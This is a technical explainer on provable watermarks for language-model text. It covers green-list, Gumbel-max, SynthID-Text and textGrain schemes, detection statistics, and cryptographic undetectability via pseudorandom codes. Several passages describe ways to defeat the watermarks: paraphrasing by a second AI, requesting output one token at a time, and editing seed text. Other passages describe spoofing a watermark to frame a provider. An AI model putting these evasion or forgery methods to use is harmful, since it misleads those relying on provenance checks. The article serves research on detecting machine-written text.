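# Provable text watermarks: what the guarantees cover, and how paraphrasing and spoofing get past them

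## What is a text watermark, and what is there to prove about one?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's word choices. Readers do not notice it, but anyone who holds a secret key can test for it. It uses no hidden characters or file labels. Google has watermarked the text of its Gemini chatbot since 2024 (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). Anthropic announced a watermark for its Claude models in August 2026. OpenAI followed for ChatGPT in October, in a notice, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), that describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Anthropic and OpenAI acted because EU law now requires providers to mark generated text.

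Watermarks are one of several kinds of tool for establishing a text's provenance, meaning which model or person wrote it and how much each contributed. They stand out because researchers have proved theorems about how they behave. Understanding what those theorems cover requires knowing where in the writing process the watermark is added.

### Random choices and keyed choices

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a next-token distribution, which gives the probability of every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. A much simpler program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" both have a good chance of coming next, and "sugary" has almost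 none. A random number determines which of the two likely words appears, so the same prompt can give different answers when run twice.

The watermark replaces that random number. The provider computes it from the key and the few tokens just before, using a pseudorandom function: a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. "Overcast" still wins in some sentences and "grey" in others. But someone who has the key can later go back over the text, recompute the number at every position, and check whether the words agree with those numbers more often than luck would allow. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves off the digits of pi, starting from some digit far down the sequence, instead of rolling dice. The game plays as it always did, and yet anyone who compares the record of moves with pi can recognise it afterwards. The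 check requires neither the model nor the prompt, only the text and the key. (Some schemes also shift the probabilities a little, which makes the pattern stronger and changes the text.)

Watermarking works only when the model has a choice of tokens. Entropy measures that choice in bits, roughly the number of fair coin flips needed to make the draw. Two equally likely tokens give one bit. If one token has a 97% chance and a single rival has the rest, the entropy is about 0.2 bits. After "Barack", the next token is almost certainly "Obama", so the key can barely affect the choice. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), who give this example in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, point out a second difficulty with such passages, which is that a person and a machine would write the same thing, leaving hardly any difference for any method to detect. Such passages are common in computer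 code and short factual answers.

### The detector as a hypothesis test

Suppose the key colours a new half of the vocabulary green at each position, and the model favours green words where several words would fit. If someone writes without the key, whether each word is green is like the flip of a fair coin. In 200 words, they would use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √200 / 2, or roughly 7.

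Now suppose a 200-word text has 130 green words. That is 30 more than expected by chance, or 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2 standard deviations. A fair coin gives 130 or more heads in 200 flips about once in 75,000 attempts. The same share of green words is much weaker evidence in a 20-word text, because a fair coin gives 13 or more heads in 20 flips about one time in eight.

A high count lets us reject the hypothesis that the text came about without any knowledge of the key. This is slightly different from the hypothesis that a person wrote the text. A high count shows that the words depend on the key somehow, and the usual explanation is that the watermarked model chose them.

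Whoever runs the detector chooses a threshold, which determines the detector's false-positive rate (the share of unwatermarked texts it flags) and its detection rate (the share of watermarked texts it flags). Raising the threshold lowers both. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set theirs at four standard deviations, or about 128 green tokens in 200. By the coin calculation, that flags 3 unwatermarked texts in 100,000. They then generated about 500 passages of 200 tokens using a small open model with a fairly strong bias towards green, and the detector flagged 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were low-entropy passages, typically ones where the model was reproducing memorised text.

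A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector with a low enough threshold would flag every watermarked text along with many that have no watermark. If a university checks 10,000 essays written by people, it would wrongly flag about 100 of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, and probably none at a rate of 3 in 100,000. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI cited the number of false flags at scale as one reason for holding back an earlier watermark in 2024.

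The arithmetic also assumes that the coin flips are independent. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a biography that repeats the name fifty times gets fifty matches from one flip, and might score above the threshold even though a human wrote it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues address this by counting each repeated phrase only once.

### Style classifiers and stored records

A watermark detector differs from AI-detection software such as GPTZero, Pangram or Turnitin, which works without the provider's key. These products use a classifier trained on human and machine writing to assess a passage by its style, including well-known signs such as frequent use of the word "delve".

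A style classifier's error rate is measured on particular texts, and nothing guarantees the same rate for a different population of writers. *SoK*, a survey of watermarking by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), puts the best reported rates at around one error in a thousand, measured on limited collections of text. OpenAI withdrew one of its own classifiers because of low accuracy. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) notes that GPTZero's makers warned against using its results to reprimand students. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) points out that false accusations had already made the news and fell more often on non-native English speakers. The bound on a watermark's false-positive rate, by contrast, follows from the provider's random choice of key, so it holds whatever the text looks like and whoever wrote it.

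Unlike a watermark detector, a classifier works on text from any model and needs nobody's permission. A watermark detector can find only the mark that belongs to its key, and only if the provider put it there. Christ and colleagues expected in 2023 that detecting AI text by its style would become hopeless as models came closer to human prose. Three years later, vendors still sell classifiers and institutions still use them, though Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier* is surely right that their scores are not irrefutable proof.

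Instead of watermarking, a company could store every response and look texts up. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed the keyed watermark while on leave at OpenAI, raised two objections to this in a November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. A lookup service might reveal what other customers had asked the model, and it would have trouble with text that anyone would produce if asked, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers. Zhao and colleagues add that a central record cannot cover models that people download and run themselves.

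### What people want to know, and what there is to prove

The simplest use of a watermark is to check whether a model wrote a given text. Aaronson had in mind mass-produced propaganda and people who imitate someone's writing style to incriminate them, and he observed that most misuses of a chatbot require hiding its involvement. Teachers want to know whether a model wrote a student's essay. When a harmful text is attributed to a provider's model, both the provider and its accusers want to know whether the model produced it. Developers who gather training data from the web want to filter out machine-written pages, since models trained on their own output can get worse.

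These uses make very different demands. Filtering training data can tolerate the loss of a few human pages, and the people who posted the machine-written ones mostly have no reason to disguise them. An accusation of cheating needs a very low false-positive rate, and it concerns someone with every reason to disguise the text. Blaming a provider makes sense only if outsiders cannot plant its mark. So the theorems deal with several properties, which one can state in a sentence each:

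- Low false-positive rate, or soundness: the detector almost never flags a text that came about independently of the key.
- Reliable detection, or completeness: the detector flags nearly every unedited response in which the model had enough free choice.
- Distortion-free output: averaged over all keys, a single response has exactly the probability that it would have without the watermark.
- Undetectable output: no efficient observer without the key can tell the watermarked model from the ordinary one, even after many queries.
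- Robustness: the detector still flags a watermarked text after any edit from a stated class.
- Unforgeability: no efficient attacker can produce a flagged text that is far from everything the model wrote.

Cryptographers call an attacker or observer "efficient" if they have a realistic amount of computing time.

The probability in the soundness definition is the chance that the provider draws an unlucky key for a text that already exists. The guarantee therefore covers someone who has never seen the model's output, but not strictly someone who reads a chatbot's answer and rewrites it heavily, because the result may still carry a trace of the key. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) suggest in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* that as watermarked text spreads, even wholly human writing may stop being independent of the keys in use.

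If the mark is to stay hidden, a watermark can guarantee completeness only when the model has free choice in what it writes. When a prompt permits only one answer, a model that gives any other answer has visibly changed.

A coin-flip prompt shows how distortion-free output differs from undetectable output. Suppose a user asks a watermarked model to call heads or tails. With half of all keys it answers heads, and with the other half tails. The call is fair when averaged over keys, so the scheme counts as distortion-free. But the provider works with one key, and with that key the model may well answer heads every time. An observer who repeats the question will then notice the pattern. Undetectability rules this out because it applies to any number of responses taken together.

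A robustness guarantee covers only a specified class of edits, because no scheme can withstand them all. If someone replaces a chatbot's entire essay with a page of Dickens, for example, a detector that still flags the text is producing a false positive. A robustness theorem may cover, say, the replacement of a certain fraction of the tokens, and its practical value depends on whether real edits fall inside that class.

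A removal attack, also called scrubbing, tests robustness by changing a watermarked text so that the detector no longer flags it, while keeping the text useful. Aaronson conceded in the 2022 talk that having a second AI paraphrase the output would defeat the watermark, though inserting or deleting a few words would not. A spoofing attack, also called forgery, tests unforgeability by getting the detector to flag a text that the model did not write, for instance to frame the provider for something vile.

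Even an extremely low false-positive rate gives no protection against spoofing. Lin and colleagues trace this to the definition of soundness, which covers only texts produced independently of the key. A forger can collect watermarked responses, which depend on the key, and learn from them. The definition of unforgeability has to allow for such a forger. It also has to be compatible with robustness, which is why it includes the word "far". If the detector must still flag a lightly edited response, it cannot also be required to flag only the model's exact words.

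### Where the idea came from

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson recalls working out the scheme shortly after arriving at OpenAI in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. By that November, the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built a prototype, which seemed to need a few hundred tokens for a reasonable signal. Because the method wraps around the neural network without touching its internals, Aaronson could prove how many tokens a detector needs, given the average entropy of the text.

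Kirchenbauer and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, published the green-list scheme in January 2023. Christ and colleagues describe it as the first watermark for large language models with any formal guarantee, but object that it noticeably alters what the model writes. Their paper, a few months later, introduced cryptographic-style definitions of soundness, completeness and undetectability, each stated as a bound on a probability, and a scheme that satisfies all three. The term "distortion-free" comes from *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), which appeared that summer. Most of the vocabulary was in place within a year of Aaronson's talk, and *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a "flurry" of theory prompted by Aaronson and the green-list paper.

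The systems in use today are based on the same two proposals. Anthropic uses a version of Google's SynthID-Text, which it places in the family of schemes that began with Aaronson's. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), OpenAI's textGrain combines the green list's randomness with Aaronson's unbiased choice of tokens.

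## How do the watermarks now in use work, and what do they guarantee?

The green list and Aaronson's scheme both use the key and a short window of preceding tokens, usually one to four, to compute a pseudorandom number for each token in the vocabulary. Schemes differ in how these numbers influence the choice of the next token, which determines how much text a detector needs and what one can prove about the output.

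### Green lists

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the numbers to mark part of the vocabulary, say half, as green. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token, then converts the logits into probabilities. The watermark adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, which multiplies that token's weight by e^δ (about 7.4 when δ = 2) relative to tokens that aren't green. If "overcast" and "grey" start out equally likely and only "overcast" is green, the model with δ = 2 chooses "overcast" over "grey" 88% of the time.

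The detector counts the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. With half the vocabulary green, a text needs at least 16 tokens to reach a score of four, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues note, and all 16 must be green. A fair coin lands heads 16 times in a row about once in 65,000 attempts.

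Watermarked text is far from all green because the likely words often share a colour. If a model makes 100 choices, each between two equally likely words, the two words differ in colour in about half of them, and the bias has an effect only in those. With δ = 2, the model writes 69 green words on average, which gives a z-score of 3.8. Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove a lower bound on this average using a variant of entropy they call spike entropy. In this example the bound is 64. When each next token is certain, the bound drops to 50, the number expected by chance.

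The bias also changes the text. Suppose the model gives the right word a 99% chance and a wrong one 1%. With δ = 2, the wrong word appears 2.3% of the time, averaged over keys, because it gains more probability when it alone is green than it loses when it alone is red. The green-list scheme is therefore not distortion-free, whereas the schemes that follow keep the average at exactly 1%.

### Gumbel-max sampling

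Aaronson's scheme is called Gumbel-max, after a standard trick for drawing random samples. Each token gets a pseudorandom number r between 0 and 1, and the model writes the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Suppose "overcast" has probability 0.6 and r = 0.5, while "grey" has probability 0.4 and r = 0.7. Then 0.5^(1/0.6) is about 0.32 and 0.7^(1/0.4) is about 0.41, so the model writes "grey".

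This rule preserves the model's probabilities, though the reason isn't obvious. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, explains it by describing the choice as a race. Each token runs a lane of random length, −ln r, at a speed equal to its probability, and the first to finish gets written. The lane lengths follow an exponential distribution, so a token with twice the speed of another wins exactly twice as often. Each token therefore wins with exactly its own probability.

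The detector recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r). The watermark tends to pick tokens with a high r, so watermarked text scores high. In text written without the key, each r is uniform between 0 and 1, and each term averages 1. The total over n tokens then follows a Gamma(n,1) distribution, with mean n and standard deviation √n. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof, which goes back to Aaronson and Kirchner. Because the distribution is known exactly, an operator can choose any false-positive rate and look up the threshold that gives it.

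Now take the same 100 choices between two equally likely words. With equal probabilities, the rule simply picks the word with the larger r. For the larger of two uniform numbers, −ln(1 − r) averages 1 + 1/2, so the passage scores 150 on average, against 100 by chance. That is a gap of five standard deviations. The Chernoff bound, a standard upper limit on the probability of extreme totals, takes this form here:

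P(score ≥ a·n) ≤ e^(−n(a − 1 − ln a)).

With n = 100 and a = 1.5, the bound is e^(−9.45), or about 8 in 100,000. The exact probability is lower, about 6 in a million. The bound falls to 6 in a billion for 200 such choices and rises to about 1 in 110 for 50. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have a threshold near 125 for 100 tokens and would flag about 99% of these watermarked passages.

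In a 100-token passage where one word always has a 99% chance and the only alternative has 1%, the likely word is chosen almost regardless of its r, so its score averages 1.007, barely above chance. The alternative is chosen only when its r is very close to 1. It then scores 5.2 on average, but this happens only about once per passage. The expected total is 104.8. About three in ten unwatermarked passages score that high, and the detector with the 1% false-positive rate would flag only about 4% of the watermarked ones. The passage would need more than 10,000 tokens for its expected score to be five standard deviations above that of unwatermarked text.

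A general theorem covers the cases in between. As Sander, Chang and colleagues state it, the expected score is at least n + 0.645·H, where H is the passage's total entropy in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). The bound is 145 for the even choices and 103.6 for the nearly certain ones.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. It draws many candidates at random from the next-token distribution, so a likely token may appear several times. For each round, the key and the window of preceding tokens give every token a new pseudorandom value of 0 or 1. SynthID-Text compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher value, and breaks ties at random. The winners go on to the next round, and the last candidate left becomes the next token.

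Thirty rounds, a common setting, would require about a billion candidates per token, so the software instead calculates how each round changes the probabilities. This lets Google supply SynthID-Text as a logits processor, which adjusts the logits before an ordinary random draw. The detector looks up the coins of every token in a text and averages them over rounds and positions. For text generated without the key, the average is near one half.

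The collision probability C, the chance that two independent draws from the next-token distribution give the same token, determines how far the first round raises the chance that the winner's coin shows 1 above one half. If the two candidates in a pair are the same token, the winner's coin shows 1 with probability 1/2. If they differ, the probability is 3/4, because the winner's coin shows 0 only when both coins do. The overall chance is C/2 + 3(1 − C)/4, or 1/2 + (1 − C)/4. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the second term as the signal of the first round. It is 12.5 percentage points for two equally likely words and about half a point for the passage where one word has a 99% chance.

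Thirty rounds give less than thirty times this signal, because each round makes the choice of word less random. When two equally likely words have different coins, the first round turns their odds into 75 to 25. The average signal therefore falls from 12.5 points in the first round to about 11 in the second. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, prove that the expected signal never grows from one round to the next. They then weakened every round by blending in 20% of the distribution from before that round. With a small Llama model, 150-token texts and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this raised SynthID-Text's detection rate from 75.1% to 79.7%. At 250 tokens the gain was smaller, from 93.8% to 94.5%.

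The tournament is distortion-free because each token's coin is as likely to show 1 as 0, so no token gains an advantage on average over keys. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson calls SynthID "something very similar" to the Gumbel-max proposal.

Google also tested its watermark on users. Its researchers' 2024 paper in *Nature* covers about 20 million live Gemini responses, and according to Delbianco and colleagues it found no statistically significant harm in the feedback measures. With a sample that large, a sizeable average loss of quality is unlikely. Meta's evidence for TextSeal comes from 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages, which showed no perceptible difference. The theorem predicts both results for single responses. Neither test could easily have detected a loss of variety between responses, because people were judging the answers in front of them.

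### textGrain's entropy budget

Under Gumbel-max, the key and the window completely determine the next token. A tournament leaves some randomness, but the number of rounds does not directly indicate how much. OpenAI's textGrain, which Xiang Li and colleagues described in an October 2026 technical report, lets the operator set the amount of remaining randomness directly.

*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a Chinese newspaper interview with Li, explains the idea with a model that is evenly split between "warm" and "cold". Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but any single key makes the choice less random, reducing its entropy from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, or by about 12%. textGrain's entropy budget, β, caps the share of entropy lost this way.

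The sampler keeps to the budget by solving a small optimisation problem at every token, as *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* sets out:

1. The key and the window sort the vocabulary into blocks, fill a table with random numbers (one row per block, and m columns), and select one column.
2. The sampler spreads the model's probability over the cells of the table. Each row must add up to the probability of its block, and each column to 1/m.
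3. Within those limits, it puts as much probability as it can on cells with high numbers, until the key has used up its budget.
4. It draws a block from the selected column, and then a token from that block in the model's own proportions. Both draws use fresh randomness.

Each row adds up to the block's original probability, so averaging over the columns gives back the model's distribution exactly, and the scheme is distortion-free whatever the budget. At β = 0 the key has no influence, so there is no watermark. The method draws on earlier work such as *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025), which presents distortion-free watermarks designed for low-entropy text such as code.

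To score a text, the detector looks up the number in the selected column for each token's block, converts it to a value r between 0 and 1, and adds up −ln(1 − r), as Gumbel-max does. The total for unwatermarked text again follows Gamma(n,1), so the proof about false positives still holds and the budget affects only the detection rate.

The tradeoff is a weaker signal. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* compares how much text the best possible detector would need under each scheme when the model's most likely token is nearly certain. Let Δ be the probability of any other token. For unedited text, the required length grows roughly as 1/Δ under Gumbel-max and as 1/Δ² under textGrain. At Δ = 1%, ignoring constants, that means hundreds of tokens for Gumbel-max and about tens of thousands for textGrain. As the example above showed, the usual sum of scores does not get the full benefit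 of Gumbel-max, because nearly all the evidence lies in the rare words that won with an r close to 1, and the noise from all the other tokens obscures it. The paper attributes textGrain's weaker signal to the fixed number of columns in its table, and constructs a toy distortion-free scheme that uses just as much entropy but remains detectable where textGrain does not.

Any scheme that leaves the model more freedom inevitably loses some evidence. Sander and colleagues prove in *TextSeal2* that no distortion-free watermark can yield more evidence per token, on average, than the entropy its key removes. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 requires about 17 bits of evidence. A text therefore needs at least about 17 choices between two equally likely tokens if the key removes the whole bit of entropy from each, and about 140 if it removes only 0.12 bits, as in Li's example.

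### Detection on real text

Ordinary prose mixes open choices with forced ones, so only experiments can show how long a text has to be for its watermark to be detected. In OpenAI's tests on unedited passages, with a target false-positive rate of 1%, textGrain flagged about 80% of 200-token passages, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. 樊 gives about 95% for 400-token passages on psychology and notes that detection is markedly worse for mathematics. Li cautions in the same source that settings tuned on English would need retuning for Chinese, because the two languages leave a model different amounts of choice.

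Meta's researchers compared five distortion-free schemes, including SynthID-Text and their own version of textGrain, on a mid-sized open model's answers to everyday questions. They adjusted the schemes to give equally varied answers and set the false-positive rate at 0.1%. Detection depended more on the kind of text than on the choice of scheme. The five schemes detected between 81% and 91% of the everyday answers at 200 tokens, but only between 39% and 59% of answers to programming problems, which were slightly longer at 256 tokens.

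In December 2026, *Keyrings and TextOrca*, from the French AI company Mistral, reported detecting 91% to 95% of 256-token answers at the same false-positive rate, a higher share than with SynthID-Text, textGrain or TextSeal2. Mistral was testing its own scheme, as Meta was in its comparison. OpenAI had not published textGrain's code when Meta ran its tests, and the deployed settings may differ from the ones Meta tried.

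A detector can recover part of the signal by giving more weight to tokens at positions where several choices were plausible. It has neither the original model nor the prompt, so it estimates the entropy at each position with a smaller language model. In Meta's tests at 200 tokens, this raised the detection rate by 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the scheme. The weights do not depend on the key, so a poor estimate lowers the detection rate but does not invalidate the false-positive calculation. The method requires running a language model over every text the detector checks.

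Speculative decoding, which many providers use to save time, can also weaken the watermark. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model accepts or replaces them. A replacement token has to come from a different distribution than the draft did, and a common solution is to draw it with a second key. The detector then has to combine evidence from both keys with no record of which key produced each token. In Meta's tests, this lowered the detection rate at 200 tokens from 89% to 50% for SynthID-Text and from 89% to 67% for textGrain. OpenAI's own method for textGrain kept the rate at 84%, but the large model accepted fewer drafted tokens, so each round produced about 5% fewer tokens. The rate for TextSeal2, which Meta designed with this problem in mind, fell from 91% to 89%.

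### What the false-positive proof assumes

The Gamma(n,1) result requires the r values to be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They are uniform if the key had no influence on the words, but this may not hold when a person reworks a chatbot's answer.

Repetition breaks the second condition, as in the biography that keeps naming Obama. As with green lists, the remedy is to score each combination of window and token only once, but this leaves less text to score. Sander and colleagues found that in long reasoning traces from an open model, 16% of positions repeated an earlier window when the model was answering everyday questions, and 34% did when it was writing code.

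Even with this correction, *TextSeal2* does not rely on the formula for its experiments. It notes that no such formula is exact in practice, and sets each detector's threshold by scoring 10,000 unwatermarked answers under ten different keys. Mistral's detector instead computes a deliberately conservative probability, one that errs towards missing a watermark, and Mistral had the scheme's guarantees checked in the proof language Lean.

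The theorem also covers only one test on one text. A detector searching a long essay for one generated paragraph tests many overlapping stretches, and each test can raise a false alarm. TextSeal therefore divides the permitted false-alarm probability among all the stretches it searches. A teacher who runs the detector on each paragraph of an essay and reports the worst result would have to make the same correction by hand.

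### Repetition under a single key

In its basic form, "distortion-free" means that watermarking leaves the model's distribution for each token, taken separately, unchanged on average over all keys. Chen and colleagues write this as E[F(P, k)] = P, where P is the model's next-token distribution and F(P, k) is the distribution after watermarking with key k.

This does not guarantee the right distribution for a whole response. If the same window occurs twice, it produces the same numbers, so the same token is chosen again if the model's next-token probabilities are also the same. Under Gumbel-max, this can make the text repeat itself endlessly. SynthID-Text can avoid the problem by watermarking only the first occurrence of each window and sampling normally after that. A complete response then has exactly the probability it would have had without the watermark.

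Kuditipudi and colleagues solved the problem differently in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*. Their sampler reads its numbers from a fixed secret sequence, one entry per position, instead of computing them from the preceding tokens, so a repeated phrase gets new numbers each time. The guarantee covers the entire response, provided the response is no longer than the sequence. The detector, however, must find which part of the sequence lines up with the text, and it estimates the false-positive rate by comparing the result with those from randomly generated sequences.

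Repetition between responses is harder to prevent, because a provider normally keeps the same key from one request to the next. Under plain Gumbel-max, a user who asks for a second answer to the same prompt gets the first one again, word for word. Someone who repeats a prompt to get ten different product names would notice at once, and a program that takes a majority vote over twenty solutions to a problem would be counting the same solution twenty times.

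How much a deployed scheme reduces the variety of answers depends on how much entropy the key removes. The remaining entropy still lets answers differ, and by the bound above, the detector can use at most the entropy that was removed. A provider that wants easier detection therefore has to accept answers that are more alike. The number of tournament rounds and textGrain's β both control this tradeoff.

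The original TextSeal restores variety by tossing a coin before each token to choose between two keys. The detector has no record of the tosses, so it scores each token under both keys and averages the scores. With a fair coin, this halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2. In the example of 100 even choices, the gap shrinks from 5 standard deviations to about 3.5, and the detector needs twice as much text to get back to 5.

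TextSeal2 avoids that loss by merging the two keys' numbers into one and blending in fresh randomness. When their outputs were equally varied, it detected 8 to 22 percentage points more 100-token answers than its predecessor, depending on the model. Mistral's system holds several sets of keys, as many as 64 in some tests, and picks one set at random for each request. Two people who ask the same question will therefore usually get answers written under different keys.

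## What does cryptography add to the guarantee?

Drawing from many sets of keys, as Mistral does, slows the build-up of patterns across responses but does not stop it. Christ and colleagues wanted to rule out such patterns for any number of responses, so they borrowed the way cryptographers define secure encryption.

### Undetectability as a game

An observer faces two language models. One is the ordinary model. The other is either the same ordinary model again or a watermarked copy with a freshly drawn key. The observer can send both of them as many prompts as time allows, choosing each prompt in the light of earlier answers, and finally guesses whether the second model has a watermark. The scheme is undetectable if, for every efficient observer,

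|Pr(guess "watermarked" when it is) − Pr(guess "watermarked" when it is not)| ≤ negl(λ).

Here λ, the security parameter, is a number the provider chooses, often 128 in everyday cryptography. An efficient observer's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. The term negl(λ) stands for a quantity that eventually shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or any other fixed power of 1/λ. The observer may know everything about the scheme except the key.

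Under this definition, no test that anyone can run in a realistic time without the key will show a loss of quality. If the watermark made the model slightly worse at chess problems, for example, someone could win the game by testing it on them. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, acknowledge that a watermark may not strictly need to meet this standard, since some noticeable changes do no harm. They require it because nobody can measure quality in every use of a chatbot. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, add that a watermark is only one of many things a provider builds into a model, and that small losses add up.

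The guarantee must be limited to efficient observers. Christ and colleagues prove that an observer with unlimited computing time can detect any sound watermark that marks a fair share of responses, by collecting responses and trying every possible key on them. Every undetectable scheme therefore depends on an unproven assumption that some computation is infeasible. Their own scheme assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption, so it is about as safe as such assumptions get.

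### Short answers have to go unmarked

An observer can detect the watermark in a model that always calls heads, and the same is true for somewhat longer answers. Suppose a prompt has 1,024 equally likely answers, which is ten bits of entropy. Under a typical key, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% flags about ten of them. If the detector reliably flags the watermarked model's answers, nearly all of those answers must be among the ten, so an observer who asks thirty times will see the same few repeatedly. With 100 bits of entropy there are about 10³⁰ possible answers, and 1% of that is still far too many for anyone to see a repeat. Christ and colleagues prove more generally that if a scheme marks answers with t bits of entropy or fewer, an observer can detect the watermark with a number of queries that grows exponentially in t.

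Whether a response can be marked depends on its own entropy, called empirical entropy and defined as −log₂ of the response's probability, rather than on the average over responses. If a model answers "No comment" 99% of the time and otherwise writes 10,000 random binary digits, its average entropy is about 100 bits, but 99% of its responses contain almost none and have to go unmarked.

A user who can fix the beginning of each response can get around any undetectable watermark by requesting the text one token at a time, because a single token has too little entropy to hold a mark. Christ and colleagues prove that the resulting text is distributed just like the unwatermarked model's. The attack is expensive, however: by their calculation, an 8,000-token answer from GPT-4 cost $0.48 in 2023 if a user requested it all at once, and about $960 token by token.

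### A seed made of text

The construction works on binary digits. GPT-4's vocabulary had 100,277 tokens, so 17 binary digits are enough to number them all, and the model can write each token as 17 successive choices between 0 and 1.

At the start of a response, the sampler draws digits at random as usual and keeps a running total of the entropy, adding −log₂ p bits for each digit that had probability p. Once the total reaches λ bits, the sampler uses everything written so far as a seed. For each later digit, a pseudorandom function turns the key, the seed and the current position into a number u between 0 and 1, and the sampler writes a 1 if u is no larger than the model's probability of a 1. Because u is uniform, a 1 appears with exactly that probability.

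The detector has no record of where the seed ended, so it tries every possible opening stretch of the text as the seed. For each one, it recomputes the numbers u and adds up −ln u for every 1 and −ln(1 − u) for every 0. As with Gumbel-max, each term averages 1 in text written without the key. In watermarked text, every bit of entropy after the seed raises the total by 0.69.

The proof of undetectability depends on seeds not repeating, because a pseudorandom function gives fresh-looking numbers whenever its input is new. Any particular seed had a probability of at most 2^(−λ). After a trillion responses with λ = 128, the chance that the next one repeats an earlier seed is below 1 in 10²⁶. The short windows used as seeds in deployed schemes repeat often. Christ and colleagues avoid this by measuring the seed in bits of entropy instead of tokens. If the model has little choice, the sampler generates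 more tokens before it starts marking, and if it never collects λ bits, the response stays unmarked.

The seed is also the weak point, because changing a single word of it makes the pseudorandom function produce unrelated numbers for the rest of the response, and none of the opening stretches that the detector tries will match. A second version of the scheme uses each finished block of text as the seed for the next, which lets the watermark survive cropping, but two neighbouring blocks must remain intact. At one bit of entropy per token, a 128-bit seed is 128 tokens long. If an editor replaces 5% of the tokens at random, the seed has about a 1 in 700 chance of surviving, compared with 77% for a four-token window and the token after it.

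Christ and Gunn show that this kind of design must give up robustness to reduce repeated patterns. If each digit depends on a seed made of the ℓ digits before it, the watermark tolerates changes to only about one digit in ℓ, and repeats begin to show after roughly 2^(ℓ/2) responses.

### Hiding a codeword in the sampling

Their solution puts no seed in the text and instead uses a new kind of error-correcting code, called a pseudorandom code. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the recipient can recover it after some of the symbols have changed. The simplest one repeats every digit three times and takes a majority vote, and anyone who sees 000111000 will notice the structure. A pseudorandom code hides its redundancy, so that someone with the key can recognise a codeword even when many of its digits are wrong, but to everyone else any number of codewords look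 like coin flips. A watermark needs only one message, "the watermark is here", but the code must have a vast number of codewords for it.

For each response, the provider draws a new codeword and uses it in place of random numbers. When the model is evenly split between 0 and 1, it writes the codeword's digit. When it gives 1 an 80% chance, it always writes 1 if the codeword has a 1, and writes 1 in 60% of cases if the codeword has a 0. Since the codeword's digits behave like fair coin flips, a 1 still comes out 80% of the time, and the written digit matches the codeword 70% of the time. When the model is certain of a digit, the match rate falls to 50%, the same as chance.

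The response is thus a damaged copy of the codeword. Some errors occur where the model had only one plausible way to continue, and others come from later edits by a person. The decoder treats both kinds alike, so their combined share must stay below what the code can tolerate.

The watermark is undetectable because anyone who could tell the watermarked model from the ordinary one could also tell codewords from coin flips, which the code rules out. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains why, conversely, any undetectable watermark that survives some class of edits gives a pseudorandom code that survives the same edits. If the watermark is applied to a model whose every output digit is a coin flip, the responses look random without the key and the detector still recognises them after those edits, so they are the codewords of such a code.

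### Parity checks and the problems behind them

In Christ and Gunn's code, the secret key is a long list of small groups of positions in the codeword. The encoder starts with a codeword that has an even number of 1s in each group, then flips some of the digits at random and adds a fixed secret mask. To test a text, the detector removes the mask and counts the groups that have an even number of 1s. In text written without the key, about half of the groups do.

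The number of groups the detector needs rises steeply with their size. Suppose 30% of the digits are wrong by the time the text reaches the detector. Groups of three then come out even 53.2% of the time, and about 6,000 groups are enough to put the count five standard deviations above chance. Groups of ten come out even only 50.005% of the time, so the detector would need more than two billion to reach the same margin.

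However, small groups are easy to find. Among 10,000 positions there are about 170 billion groups of three, and a computer can test them all against a collection of responses. There are about 3 × 10³³ groups of ten, which is too many to test. Christ and Gunn let the group size grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length, the fastest growth that still lets the code tolerate a constant share of errors.

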